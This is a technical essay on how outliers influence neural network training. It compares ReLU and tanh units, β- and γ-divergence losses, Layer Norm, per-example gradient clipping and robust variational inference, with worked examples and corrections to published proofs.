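The residual factor y − p always lies between −1 and 1, so the pull of a wrong label at a given input is no larger than the gradient factor there. Changing a label from 1 to 0 changes the pull by exactly the gradient factor, however confident the network was.

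A distant input has no such limit. Suppose the one-unit network supplies g(x) = 2 + 1.5 · max(0, 1 + x). At x = 10 the output is 18.5, and the classifier is almost certain of class 1. An example there with label 1 pulls on w by about 0.00000014. With label 0, the pull is −15 at x = 10, −150 at x = 100 and −1,500 at x = 1,000. The pull grew like the square of the distance under squared error, but here it grows only in proportion to the distance because p cannot exceed 1. The pull on the biases stays bounded, so Futami and colleagues' statement about biases does hold for cross-entropy.

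Hein and colleagues show that ReLU classifiers normally make confident predictions far from the data. Their theorem covers any number of classes and assumes that no two class outputs have the same linear coefficients in any region. In almost every direction, the probability of one class then tends to 1 as the input moves outwards. The pull of an example with that label tends to zero, because the residual factor shrinks exponentially while the gradient factor grows only linearly. With any other label, the residual factor approaches its largest size. The gap between the outputs for the predicted and labelled classes also diverges, so the lower bound from regression applies to this gap, and the pull on every weight matrix of a fully connected classifier grows without limit, in proportion to the distance.

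Perceptron-style training, in which only misclassified examples change the weights, also allows unbounded influence. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) derives the update for a network with one hidden layer. A hidden unit's incoming weights change only if the network misclassifies the example and the unit fires, and the size of the change is proportional to the norm of the input vector.

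This growth makes influence unbounded only if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An image's influence is bounded for the same reason. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, has a Euclidean norm of at most 28.

### Hidden units with bounded output

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. A network with one tanh unit has f(x) = a + v · tanh(wx + b), and its derivatives for the inner and outer weights are

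∂f/∂w = v · x / cosh²(wx + b)

∂f/∂v = tanh(wx + b)

The second of these derivatives never exceeds 1 in size. The first tends to zero as x goes to plus or minus infinity, because cosh² grows exponentially, much faster than x. The prediction is also bounded, so the residual is bounded for a fixed target. With the same four weights as before and y = 2, the pull on w peaks at about 1.5 in size, near x = −1.8. At x = 10 it has fallen to about 0.00000003, compared with 247.5 for the ReLU unit.

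Futami and colleagues conclude from these limits that tanh units bound the effect of input outliers under ordinary training, in both regression and classification. Tanh units do not bound the effect of output outliers in regression, because the residual still grows with y. However, the calculation uses a network with a single scalar input. In such a network, if w is not zero, wx + b goes to infinity whenever x does, so the unit saturates, meaning it reaches the flat part of its curve.

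This is no longer true with two inputs. Suppose the unit's total input is x₁ + x₂ + 1 and the example's input is (t, −t). The total input is then 1 for every t, so the unit stays on the steep part of its curve however far the example moves. With v = 1.5 and a = 2, the prediction is always about 3.14, and its derivative with respect to the first incoming weight is 1.5t/cosh²(1), or about 0.63t. If y = 2, the pull on that weight is about −0.72t, which is −72 at t = 100 and −720 at t = 1,000. So for any single fixed set of weights of this kind, tanh does not bound the influence of input outliers in two or more dimensions. Futami and colleagues average over a distribution of weights, which can change the result because the total input cannot stay constant for all weights at once.

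The same thing happens in classification, even when the label is correct. If g(x) comes from the tanh network, the probability of class 1 at (t, −t) stays at about 0.96. The residual factor for label 1 is then about 0.04, and the pull on the first incoming weight is about 0.026t, or 26 at t = 1,000. For label 0, the pull at the same t is about −604. When a ReLU classifier becomes ever more certain of the correct label as an example moves farther away, the example's pull falls to zero, but here the probability does not keep rising with t.

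In deeper tanh networks, only the first layer's weights are exposed in this way. Every later layer receives activations between −1 and 1, so the activation factor in its gradient is bounded. The backward term for the first layer is also bounded, but it generally does not vanish, because the later units receive bounded total inputs and so do not saturate completely.

Tanh units protect against most input outliers. In the two-input example, the unit responds appreciably only if its total input is between about −3 and 3, so it is vulnerable only to inputs in a strip about 4.2 wide. An outlier in a random direction at a distance of 1,000 from the origin lands in that strip about once in 740 times, whereas the ReLU unit with the same incoming weights is on for half of all directions. However, someone who knows the weights can place an outlier in the strip every time.

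*rSDNet* (2026), which proposes a robust training method for classifiers, reaches a similar conclusion about architecture. With its loss, whether distant inputs have bounded influence depends primarily on how fast the network's gradients grow. It compares three small networks with one input, and the gradient grows linearly in two and stays bounded in the third. Gradients also stay bounded in radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near fixed centres. Far from every centre, the derivatives with respect to the output weights fall to zero in all directions, so no strip of vulnerable inputs extends to infinity.

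### Werner's comparison of activation functions

Werner compared a bounded activation function, the logistic, with an unbounded one, softplus, on simulated regression data. The logistic function has the same shape as tanh but runs from 0 to 1. Softplus, log(1 + e^s), is a smooth approximation to ReLU. The networks had either two hidden layers of ten units each or ten hidden layers of five units each.

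The clean inputs had 5, 20 or 50 independent standard normal coordinates, and the training sets contained 150, 500 or 1,000 examples. Werner replaced either the targets or the whole input vectors of 10%, 25% or 40% of the training examples with values centred on 10, 100 or 1,000. For each configuration he trained on 100 data sets and measured the squared error on clean test data.

With logistic units, contaminated inputs generally raised the test error only slightly on the smaller data sets, and in some configurations the error was lower than after training on clean data. With softplus units, contaminated inputs led to large test errors, and fewer networks converged. Contaminated targets hurt performance with either activation function. Werner concludes that a bounded activation function can protect against contaminated inputs but not against contaminated targets. He also found that deep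 softplus networks were much more brittle than shallow ones, even on clean data, and suggests this may be partly because activations grow from layer to layer.

These results agree with the calculation for ReLU and for a single tanh unit, but they don't measure influence directly, because influence describes the effect of an infinitesimal share of contamination and the share here was at least 10%. Werner also had to use a training method that uses only the sign of each gradient, because ordinary backpropagation produced exploding gradients when the outliers were large.

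The contaminated inputs also all lay in nearly the same direction, because Werner drew each one around a point whose coordinates were all 10, all 100 or all 1,000. The total input to a first-layer unit is then very large unless the unit's incoming weights almost cancel, so a logistic unit would usually saturate. Werner therefore tested bounded activation functions mostly where they work well, and did not search for the directions in which a unit's total input stays constant.

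## Robust losses that bound the influence on trained weights

Gaussian β-weighting comes from changing the measure of distance between data and model that training minimises. With this weighting, the residual factor returns to zero as the error grows. It works the same way for a neural network as for a straight line, except that the network's gradient factor replaces the input.

### The β-divergence and its weights

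Maximum likelihood chooses the model density p that is closest to the data density g in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(g/p) over the data. The logarithm of p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so one observation that is nearly impossible under the model can dominate the fit. In 1998 Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones proposed a measure that uses powers of the densities instead. They named it the density power divergence, and it now also goes by the name β-divergence:

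d_β(g, p) = ∫ [p^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) · p^β · g + (1/β) · g^(1+β)]

It tends to the Kullback–Leibler divergence as β approaches 0, and at β = 1 it is the integral of (p − g)².

The last term does not involve the model, and the middle term is an average of p^β over the data, so we never have to estimate g. For observations z₁, …, z_n we minimise

∫ p^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) · (1/n) Σ p(z_i)^β

The gradient of p^β is β · p^β · ∇log p. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero therefore gives the fitting equation that Futami and colleagues use:

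(1/n) Σ p(z_i)^β · ∇log p(z_i) = E_p[p^β · ∇log p]

The left side multiplies each example's log-likelihood gradient by the example's density under the model, raised to the power β, so improbable examples count for little. The right side is the expected value of the left side if the data came from the model, and subtracting it keeps the weighting from biasing the fit.

In regression, p is the density of the target given the input. For Gaussian noise with scale σ, the right-hand side is zero for the network's weights because positive and negative residuals cancel, and what remains is

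Σ exp(−βr_i²/2σ²) · r_i · ∂f(x_i)/∂θ = 0

This is the least-squares equation with a weight on each example. At β = 0.5 the weight is 0.78 for a residual of σ, 0.37 for 2σ, 0.11 for 3σ and 0.002 for 5σ.

The noise scale usually has to come from the same data. Its equation has a correction that does not vanish:

σ² = Σ w_i r_i² / (Σ w_i − nβ/(1+β)^1.5)

where w_i is the exponential weight. (Ghosh and Jana print β/(1+β) in the denominator, but their own derivative of the loss leads to the exponent 1.5.) An example with an absurd target has a weight of zero here but still counts towards n, so it makes the denominator smaller and σ larger. At β = 0.5, such examples have an influence of σ/3 on the noise scale, so a 1% share of them raises it by about 0.3%.

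### The γ-divergence

The γ-divergence, which Fujisawa and Eguchi introduced in 2008, removes this remaining effect by taking logarithms of the three integrals:

D_γ(g, p) = (1/(γ(1+γ))) log ∫ g^(1+γ) − (1/γ) log ∫ g · p^γ + (1/(1+γ)) log ∫ p^(1+γ)

Suppose a share ε of the data lies where p is practically zero. The middle integral is then 1 − ε times its value for the clean data. The logarithm turns that factor into an added constant, which doesn't affect where the minimum lies. This holds even when ε is large, as long as the outliers remain improbable under the fitted model. With the β-divergence, the factor 1 − ε stays inside the sum and changes the relative weight of the two terms.

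In the fitting equation, the γ-divergence divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. For Gaussian noise the scale becomes

σ² = (1 + γ) · Σ w_i r_i² / Σ w_i

so an example with zero weight drops out entirely. If σ is fixed, the two divergences give the same equation for the network's weights when β = γ. Calculations of the residual factor below therefore apply to both.

### The theorem for trained weights

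Ghosh and Jana's method, rRNet, minimises the β-loss over the network's weights and σ in turn, keeping σ above a small positive lower bound. Without this bound, the loss may have no minimum. For example, at β = 0.5, if the network fits more than 27% of the targets exactly, the loss decreases without limit as σ approaches zero.

Their theorem first assumes that the network is twice differentiable in its weights, that the targets follow the model at every observed input, and that the noise density is log-concave and the same at every input. Symmetric noise makes the influence on the weights separate from the influence on σ. Write g_i for the gradient factor of example i and M for the sum of g_j g_jᵀ over all the examples. If a small share of the distribution of the i-th target moves to a value t, which lies r = t − f(x_i) above the prediction, then the influence on the weights under Gaussian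 noise is

IF_i(t) = κ(r) · M⁻¹ g_i, where κ(r) = (1+β)^1.5 · r · exp(−βr²/2σ²)

A pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse of M where redundant weights make M singular. The contamination affects one example's target rather than the whole data set, so this expression is 1/n of the influence function in the earlier sections. The second derivatives of the network drop out because they multiply the average residual factor, which is zero when the data follow the model.

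For any β above 0, κ is bounded, so the influence of a corrupted target is bounded at each observed input. The same is true for other log-concave noise densities, where the residual factor is the derivative of the log density times the density to the power β. This product goes to zero as the residual grows because a log-concave density falls at least exponentially. With Laplace noise, for example, absolute error becomes a redescending loss.

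With β above 0, the β-weighting also bounds the influence of a corrupted target on σ. Ghosh and Jana show that this influence is unbounded for every log-concave noise density when σ is estimated by maximum likelihood along with the weights. This includes Laplace noise, even though it bounds the influence on the weights, because its scale estimate is proportional to the mean absolute residual, and a single residual has unbounded influence on a mean.

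### How large the influence can get

The function κ has its peak at r = σ/√β, where it equals

σ(1+β)^1.5 / √(βe)

A larger β has two opposing effects on this peak. It lowers the maximum of the weighted residual r · exp(−βr²/2σ²), which is σ/√(βe). But it also reduces the weight of the genuine examples, so the curvature they supply falls by a factor of (1+β)^1.5 and the fit moves more easily. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the peak to zero gives 3β = 1 + β, so the peak is lowest at β = 0.5.

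The efficiency in the table is the precision relative to least squares on clean Gaussian data, which works out as (1+2β)^1.5/(1+β)³.

| β | Largest κ | Residual at the peak | κ at a residual of 5σ | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | unbounded | none | 5σ | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.21σ | 3.16σ | 1.65σ | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.58σ | 1.41σ | 0.018σ | 84% |
| 1 | 1.72σ | σ | 0.00005σ | 65% |

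Raising β always makes the influence of gross errors return to zero faster, but beyond 0.5 it also raises the worst-case influence. Ghosh and Jana advise against values above 1 because they reduce efficiency, and suggest choosing β between 0 and 1 by cross-validation, with the largest errors trimmed.

Huber's loss with a cut-off of 1.345 has a peak influence factor of about 1.64σ and an efficiency of 95%. With β = 0.5, the peak is only 4% lower and the efficiency is 11 percentage points lower. That is a poor trade-off for worst-case influence alone, but β = 0.5 reduces the influence of large residuals far more. A target 5σ from the prediction has an influence factor of 0.018σ with β = 0.5, compared with 1.64σ with Huber's loss.

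### From smooth networks to ReLU

The theorem requires a twice-differentiable network, which a ReLU network is not, so Ghosh and Jana apply it to networks with the smooth activation log(1 + e^(ms))/m and let m grow. The gap between this function and max(0, s) is largest at s = 0, where it equals (log 2)/m, or about 0.007 for m = 100.

They then prove that the smooth network's loss and its minimiser converge to those of the ReLU network as m grows, provided that the weights and σ lie in a closed, bounded set. In the one-unit network, the predictions differ from those of the smooth version by up to |v|(log 2)/m, where v is the outer weight. The weights need a limit because, if v could be any size, no single m would make this gap small for every v.

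Finally, they define the influence function of the ReLU network as the limit of the smooth networks' influence functions. The formula is the same, except that g_i now uses the ReLU's derivatives. As m grows, the slope of the smooth activation, 1/(1 + e^(−ms)), tends to 1 for a unit that is on, 0 for a unit that is off, and 1/2 for a unit whose input s is exactly 0.

The definition is needed because the minimisers can converge without their rates of change converging. For example, the function sin(m²ε)/m shrinks to zero everywhere as m grows, yet its slope at ε = 0 is m. But if no observed input puts a unit exactly at its switch, the ReLU loss is smooth near the fitted weights, so we can differentiate it directly and get the same formula. Ghosh and Jana's example meets this condition, since the unit switches at −1 and none of the 50 inputs is −1.

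At a switch, the second derivative of the smooth activation is m/4, which grows without limit as m increases. The term containing this derivative disappears only because the residual factor averages zero under the model. If the targets do not follow the model and an input sits exactly at a switch, the limit needs a separate argument.

### Which points the bound covers

The theorem covers only contaminating points whose input is already in the data. Ghosh and Jana first prove that for each such input x_i, the influence is bounded over all real targets t. This boundedness in the output holds for ReLU networks.

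They also give a bound that covers all the observed inputs together, if the gradient factors at x₁, x₂, … also have a common upper limit. A fixed data set always meets this condition, because the largest of finitely many numbers is finite. The condition matters when we want the same bound to hold as more data arrive. If the inputs are normally distributed, the most extreme one moves farther out as the sample grows, and the gradient factor of a ReLU network generally grows with it.

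Neither bound covers an outlier at an arbitrary new input. Ghosh and Jana explain in an appendix that robustness against contaminated inputs needs a uniformly bounded gradient, which the usual conditions on the layers provide only when the inputs and weights lie in bounded sets. A ReLU network with unrestricted inputs does not meet this condition. The paper's general statement that rRNet has bounded influence for every positive β is therefore correct for corrupted targets, but it does not establish a bound over all pairs (x, y).

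The one-unit network f(x) = 2 + 1.5 · max(0, 1 + x) shows the difference. Take β = 0.5 and σ = 1. The pull on the inner weight w is

r · exp(−r²/4) · 1.5x

wherever the unit is on. If the target is always 2, the residual is −1.5(1 + x), and the pull never exceeds about 0.53 in size. This maximum is near x = 0.73. At x = 10 the pull is smaller than 10⁻²⁶, compared with 247.5 under squared error.

If the target instead stays one unit above the prediction, the weight stays at 0.78 and the pull is about 1.17x, which is 11.7 at x = 10 and 1,170 at x = 1,000. Squared error gives 1.5x, so the weighting reduces the pull by only 22%. The influence is larger than under least squares because the weighting also reduces the curvature of the genuine data. For a residual of σ, κ is 1.43σ at β = 0.5 and σ for least squares. The β-weighted fit is more sensitive than least squares for any residual below about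 1.56σ.

As with the straight line, adding one whole example at such a point changes the fit very little.

For some ReLU networks, β-weighting does not bound the influence in the input even when the target is fixed. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) predicts 1 for every x ≥ 1, so an example there with a target of 2 always has a residual of 1. Its weighted gradient with respect to the first inner weight has size 0.78x, which grows without bound as x increases.

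In classification, the weight is the model's probability for the given label, raised to the power β. Suppose the one-unit network supplies the classifier's output g(x) and an example at x = 10 is wrongly labelled 0. Cross-entropy gives a pull of −15 on w. At β = 0.5 the weight is about 0.0001, which reduces the pull to −0.0014, and the correction term is far smaller. This reduction again depends on the network's confidence, so a distant mislabelled example keeps most of its pull if g(x) stays near zero in its direction.

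### Limiting the range of the inputs

For fixed weights, the gradient factor is bounded if the inputs are bounded. When x lies between 0 and 1, the four derivatives of the one-unit network are at most 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 1, so the gradient factor has a length of at most about 3.1. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the residual factor r · exp(−r²/4) is at most 0.86, so no example in this range has a pull longer than 2.7. Ghosh and Jana scale the inputs to the interval from 0 to 1 in their experiments on real data.

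Scaling inputs by the smallest and largest values in the training data does not solve the problem of distant inputs. If the genuine inputs lie between 0 and 5 and one outlier is at 1,000, scaling moves the outlier to 1 and the genuine inputs into the interval from 0 to 0.005. For a line through the origin, this does not change the predictions. Scaling divides both the outlier's gradient factor and the genuine inputs by 1,000, so the outlier has as much leverage as before.

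The limits on inputs have to come from knowledge of which inputs are possible. We can then reject an example whose input is outside the limits, or move the input to the nearest limit. Moving it works well with a redescending loss. For example, the point (1000, 1504.5) lies 1 above the one-unit network's prediction. If the largest permitted input is 5, the point becomes (5, 1504.5), its residual rises from 1 to 1493.5, and its weight falls to nearly zero. But a correct and very informative example at x = 1000 would also lose its weight.

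### Normalisation inside the network

Layer Norm subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides them by their standard deviation. Far out along a ray, the outputs of a ReLU layer and their standard deviation usually grow in proportion to the distance t, so the normalised values approach constants and later layers receive bounded activations. For weights before the Layer Norm, the activations still grow in proportion to t, but dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the effect of any change by a factor of about t, which cancels this growth.

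Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a bound of this kind for fully connected networks, including those with ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width. They study the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the gradient factors at two inputs, so the kernel of an input with itself is the squared length of its gradient factor. They show that a single Layer Norm anywhere in the network is enough to bound this squared length by the same constant for all inputs.

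ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units were also trained on three simple curves. Beyond the data, the predictions continued in a straight line without Layer Norm but quickly levelled off with it. The position of Layer Norm in the network made little difference. The measured kernel was orders of magnitude larger in the networks without Layer Norm.

These results assume training with squared error, under which an output outlier still has unbounded influence. But the bound on the gradient factor comes from the architecture, so a robust loss that also bounds the residual factor makes the influence bounded over all input-output pairs, at least where the infinite-width description holds.

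The bound can fail for a particular finite network if the Layer Norm follows the first linear layer and moving the input in some direction changes the total input of every hidden unit by the same amount. Subtracting the mean cancels the change, so the normalised values stay constant while the derivatives with respect to the first weights generally grow with the distance. Such a direction always exists if the layer has at least three units and no more units than the network has inputs, but a wider layer usually has none. Ziomek and colleagues prove that the predictions have no common limit over all the weights that minimise the training loss, so their guarantee depends on which of those weights gradient descent reaches.

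A network whose predictions level off also can't follow a real trend that continues. Protecting against distant outliers this way therefore worsens the fit to correct distant examples. Limiting the inputs has the same drawback.

### Weights that depend on the gradient

Bounded-influence regression reduces the weight of examples with distant inputs. In a ReLU network the distance of the input is a poor guide, because a distant input can have a small gradient factor if it switches most units off. We can use the length of the gradient factor itself, and multiply each example's pull by

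min(1, c/‖∂f/∂θ‖)

for some limit c. The pull is then at most c times the largest residual factor for every input and every target. At x = 1,000, the gradient factor of the one-unit network is about 1,803 long, so with c = 3 the weight is 0.0017.

This length depends on how we write the network. Doubling w and b and halving v leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the derivative with respect to w and doubles the derivative with respect to v. Statistical leverage, which for a network is h_i = g_iᵀ M⁺ g_i, where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, is the same for both versions. But if the network has at least as many weights as there are examples, and the gradient factors are linearly independent, h_i equals 1 for every example, so leverage can't identify the unusual ones.

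### Clipping each example's gradient

Per-example gradient clipping shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a threshold c. With squared error, this is a form of bounded-influence regression. The gradient has length |r| · ‖∂f/∂θ‖, so clipping leaves it unchanged when |r| is at most c/‖∂f/∂θ‖ and otherwise reduces its length to c. This limits the residual r as Huber's loss does, but with a cutoff that shrinks as ‖∂f/∂θ‖ grows, as in Schweppe-type weighting.

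The table gives the length of the pull on all four weights of the one-unit network, with σ = 1 and c = 3.

| Example | Residual | Squared error | β = 0.5 | Squared error, clipped | β = 0.5, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4.5), ordinary | 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| (0, 100), wrong target | 96.5 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (1000, 2), distant and far from the fit | −1,501.5 | 2.7 million | 0 | 3 | 0 |
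| (1000, 1504.5), distant and near the fit | 1 | 1,803 | 1,404 | 3 | 3 |

Clipping alone bounds the pull over all input-target pairs, but an example with a grossly wrong target keeps a pull of 3 no matter how large the error is. β-weighting alone removes that pull, but it doesn't bound the pull of an example with a distant input and a target near the fit. Using both bounds the pull everywhere and makes it practically zero for gross errors in the target.

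Clipping each example's gradient before averaging limits its influence more than clipping the average does. Ordinary training usually clips the average gradient of a batch. If one example's gradient is a million times longer than the rest, the average points almost entirely in its direction, and clipping changes only the length of the step. The reinforcement-learning paper *EasyPPO* (2026) analyses an intermediate method, which divides a batch of B examples into mini-batches of m, clips the average gradient of each to length at most c, and averages the results. Replacing one example's gradient with any other vector changes only one of the B/m clipped terms, so the overall average moves by at most 2cm/B. With 64 examples and c = 1, this limit is 2 when we clip the whole batch's average, 0.25 with mini-batches of eight, and about 0.03 when we clip every example. However, smaller mini-batches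 have noisier gradients, so clipping affects ordinary examples more often.

*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) notes that per-example clipping has so far been used mainly to protect privacy, by limiting what a model can learn from any one record. Nobile and Grohs use it to speed up training when the gradients are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are common enough for the variance to be infinite. In training an image classifier on CIFAR-100, it outperformed both unclipped training and ordinary clipping, even counting the extra computing time. When they trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters, clipping each mini-batch separately also worked better than clipping once at the end, with almost no extra computation.

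Their convergence theorem does not establish bounded influence, and in one respect it suggests the opposite. The clipping threshold rises with an example's position in the batch, so clipping causes less bias as batches grow. In the limit, training reaches a point where the gradient of the ordinary average loss is zero, and that average includes any outliers at full weight. In one experiment the threshold for the k-th of 64 examples was k, so the last example could contribute up to 64/64 = 1 to the average gradient, as much as ordinary clipping allowed the whole batch.

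With a fixed threshold c, the bound on each step leads to a bound on the influence on the trained weights. If training ends where the average clipped gradient is zero, differentiating this condition as before gives an influence of −A⁻¹ times the clipped gradient, where A is the derivative of the average clipped gradient with respect to the weights. This influence is bounded over all pairs if A is invertible. The bound does not shrink in proportion to c, because clipped examples contribute less curvature to A. For Huber's estimate of the centre of a standard normal distribution, lowering the cut-off from 1.345 to 0.1 reduces the largest influence only from 1.64 to 1.26.

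A fixed threshold c also has to work for gradients whose typical size changes during training. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a method by Merad and Gaïffas that sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of the observed gradient lengths. One extreme gradient hardly moves a quantile, so it can't raise the threshold by much. According to the same paper, very few studies have examined how outliers affect the convergence of training algorithms.

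## Bounded influence with a distribution over weights

Clipping and β-weighting, as described so far, produce one value for each weight, whereas Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over the weights. This matters for a distant example near the fit, because a target that one set of weights predicts well lies far from the predictions of most others. Futami and colleagues work in this setting. In the abstract of the version of their paper published in 2018, they say that they prove bounded influence for deep ReLU networks and that their method is therefore robust to both input and output outliers.

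### Variational inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution p(θ) over the weights and multiplies it by the probability that the weights give to the observed targets. The result, after rescaling so that it integrates to 1, is the posterior:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · Π p(y_i | x_i, θ)

For a neural network, the rescaling requires an integral over all possible weights, which nobody can compute exactly. Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. Zellner showed in 1988 that the posterior is the distribution q that minimises

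−E_q[Σ log p(y_i | x_i, θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term measures how badly q fits the data, and the second measures how far q has moved from the prior. Variational inference minimises the same expression over a simple family of distributions. Futami and colleagues use the mean-field Gaussian family, in which every weight has an independent normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation.

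Suppose 100 clean examples lie on the line through the origin with slope 2, and their squared inputs sum to 100. With unit noise and a standard normal prior, the posterior for the slope is normal with mean 1.98 and standard deviation 0.0995. Variational inference finds this posterior exactly because there is only one weight.

With several weights, the approximation is often too narrow. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) shows that for two jointly normal weights, the mean-field method gets both means right but underestimates the variances if the weights are correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, the mean-field standard deviation is 14% of the true one.

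### Replacing the data-fit term

Futami and colleagues keep the KL term and replace each log-likelihood by the corresponding term of the β-divergence:

u_β(z, θ) = ((1+β)/β) · p(y | x, θ)^β − ∫ p(t | x, θ)^(1+β) dt

Here z = (x, y), and t runs over all possible targets. If q can be any distribution, the minimum is

q(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp(Σ u_β(z_i, θ))

Ghosh and Basu proposed the same distribution in 2016 and called it a pseudo-posterior. Each example still multiplies the prior by its own factor, although the distribution does not follow from Bayes' theorem.

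With β above 0, that factor has a limited range. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed scale of 1, the integral is a constant, and at β = 0.1 the other term lies between 0 and about 10. One example can then change the relative probability of two sets of weights by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. Under the ordinary likelihood, this change has no limit. It is a factor of e^50 if one set of weights predicts a target exactly and another misses it by 10.

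The γ-divergence takes the logarithm of a sum over examples, so its pseudo-posterior does not split into one factor per example. Futami and colleagues therefore use an equivalent form without the logarithm, which lets the pseudo-posterior split this way. With Gaussian noise of fixed scale and β = γ, this form differs from the β-divergence version only by constants.

Both replacements make the balance between data and prior depend on the units of the target. If we record y in millimetres instead of metres, every density falls by a factor of 1,000 and p^0.1 falls by half, so the data count for half as much relative to the prior.

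### The influence function and the table of results

Let λ contain the mean and standard deviation of every weight, and let H be the Hessian with respect to λ of the quantity that variational inference minimises. Differentiating the condition for a minimum, as for single weights, gives

IF(z) = H⁻¹ · ∂/∂λ [N · E_q u(z, θ) − KL(q ‖ prior)]

where N is the number of training examples. For ordinary variational inference u is the log-likelihood, and for the robust versions it is the β or γ term. This is the theorem of Futami and colleagues with one sign corrected. They print a plus before the KL term, but the influence must average to zero over the training data, and only a minus achieves that. The KL term does not depend on z, so the slip has no effect on whether the influence is bounded.

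They report the following results for the influence on the weight matrices, where "x" means that only the input goes to infinity and "y" means that only the target does.

| Activation | Regression, ordinary | Regression, β or γ | Classification, ordinary | Classification, β or γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x unbounded, y unbounded | x bounded, y bounded | x unbounded | x bounded |
| ReLU | x unbounded, y unbounded | x bounded, y bounded | x unbounded | x bounded |
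| Tanh | x bounded, y unbounded | x bounded, y bounded | x bounded | x bounded |

The argument in their appendix for the "bounded" entries under β and γ rests on four premises:

- The optimal λ responds smoothly to a small contamination, and H has an inverse.
- The contaminating example affects the posterior means only through the average of its weighted gradient over q.
- For each fixed set of weights, this gradient goes to zero as x or y goes to infinity.
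- The average over q then goes to zero as well.

### Whether the optimum responds smoothly

A smooth response is more plausible for a distribution over weights than for single weights. Averaging over Gaussian weights smooths the kinks of the ReLU, so we do not need the limit of smooth networks that Ghosh and Jana use. The prior also removes the redundancy in the one-unit network, because rescaling w, b and v changes the distance of q from the prior even when the predictions stay the same.

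Giordano and colleagues state conditions under which a variational optimum has a derivative. The objective must be twice continuously differentiable, and the optimum must be a strict local minimum away from the edge of the permitted region. They prove a formula with the same inverse Hessian for any small smooth change to the log posterior, such as adding an example with a small weight. A strict minimum does not guarantee a positive-definite Hessian, although they say it does. For example, the function m⁴ has a strict minimum at zero, where its second derivative is zero.

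This can happen in a very small network. Let f = vw, with a standard normal prior on each weight and unit noise, and suppose that two observed targets have average ȳ. If ȳ is between 0 and 1, ordinary mean-field inference sets both posterior means to zero. Above 1, the two means are equal in size, and the square of each is (ȳ − 1)(2ȳ + 1)/(2ȳ). Raising ȳ from 1 to 1.01 therefore increases the size of each mean from 0 to 0.12, and the rate of change at ȳ = 1 is infinite. Under the exact posterior, both means stay at zero for every ȳ, because (v, w) and (−v, −w) have equal probability.

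Data sets that make H singular in this way are exceptional. For other data sets, H has an inverse that does not depend on z, so the inverse affects how large the influence is but not whether it is bounded.

### Why the means are not enough

To move the derivative inside the average, Futami and colleagues use an identity for Gaussian distributions. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014) gives it as Bonnet's theorem:

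∂/∂m E_q[u(θ)] = E_q[∂u/∂θ]

where m is the mean of a weight. Futami and colleagues have a minus sign on the right, which again does not matter for boundedness. The theorem as stated requires u to be twice differentiable, and a ReLU network fails this at its kinks, but a Gaussian distribution gives the kinks zero probability and the identity still holds.

Their choice of parameters causes a more serious problem. The identity is valid if we change the mean and hold the variance fixed. But Futami and colleagues describe each Gaussian by E[θ] and E[θ²], and changing E[θ] while holding E[θ²] fixed also changes the variance. By Price's theorem, the counterpart of Bonnet's for variances, this adds a term containing the average second derivative of u, which their proof leaves out.

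The analysis then covers only the mean weights, E[θ]. But the inverse Hessian multiplies the whole gradient, so in a network with hidden layers, the gradient with respect to the standard deviations generally affects the means too. That gradient can be large even when the gradient with respect to a mean is zero. Suppose an output weight has standard deviation s, the hidden activation is h, and the target equals the mean prediction. Under squared error, the example's gradient with respect to the weight's mean is zero, but its gradient with respect to the standard deviation has magnitude sh², which grows without limit as h increases. A proof that influence on the means is bounded must therefore bound both gradients.

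### The limit for fixed weights

For fixed weights, the β-weighted gradient goes to zero as y grows, but it may not go to zero as x grows if two hidden units cancel exactly, as in the network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Under a continuous distribution over weights, such an exact cancellation has zero probability. Along any fixed ray of inputs, almost every set of weights either makes the prediction diverge or switches off an entire hidden layer. If a layer is off, the gradient for the weights before it is zero, but the pull on later parameters can be non-zero. In the one-unit network, the pull on the output bias a is then (y − a) · exp(−β(y − a)²/2). The gradient is therefore bounded along the ray for almost every set of weights, though it may not go to zero.

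This holds for a fixed target. If the target moves outwards with the prediction, a single set of weights still has an unbounded pull. Even with a fixed target, at every distance some weights keep the residual small. For the line f = wx, these are the weights near y/x. As x grows, the width of this band of weights shrinks in proportion to 1/x, while their gradient grows in proportion to x. The product of width and gradient does not shrink, so we cannot ignore the band when we average over the weights.

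### The limit of the average

The usual argument for moving a limit inside an average requires one integrable function that bounds the gradient for every x, and no such function exists for the line. For a given weight w and target y, the largest weighted gradient over all x is proportional to 1/|w|, whose average over a Gaussian distribution is infinite.

In linear regression the average happens to go to zero anyway, because the positive and negative residuals in the narrow band cancel. In logistic regression they do not. Let the classifier's output be g = wx + b, with label 1. For each w other than zero, the weighted gradient goes to zero as x goes to infinity, as Futami and colleagues calculate. Its average instead goes to

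q(0)/β

where q(0) is the posterior density of w at zero. For a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, this is about 1.1 at β = 0.1. The correction term in u_β averages to zero in the limit. The influence is bounded, then, but it does not disappear.

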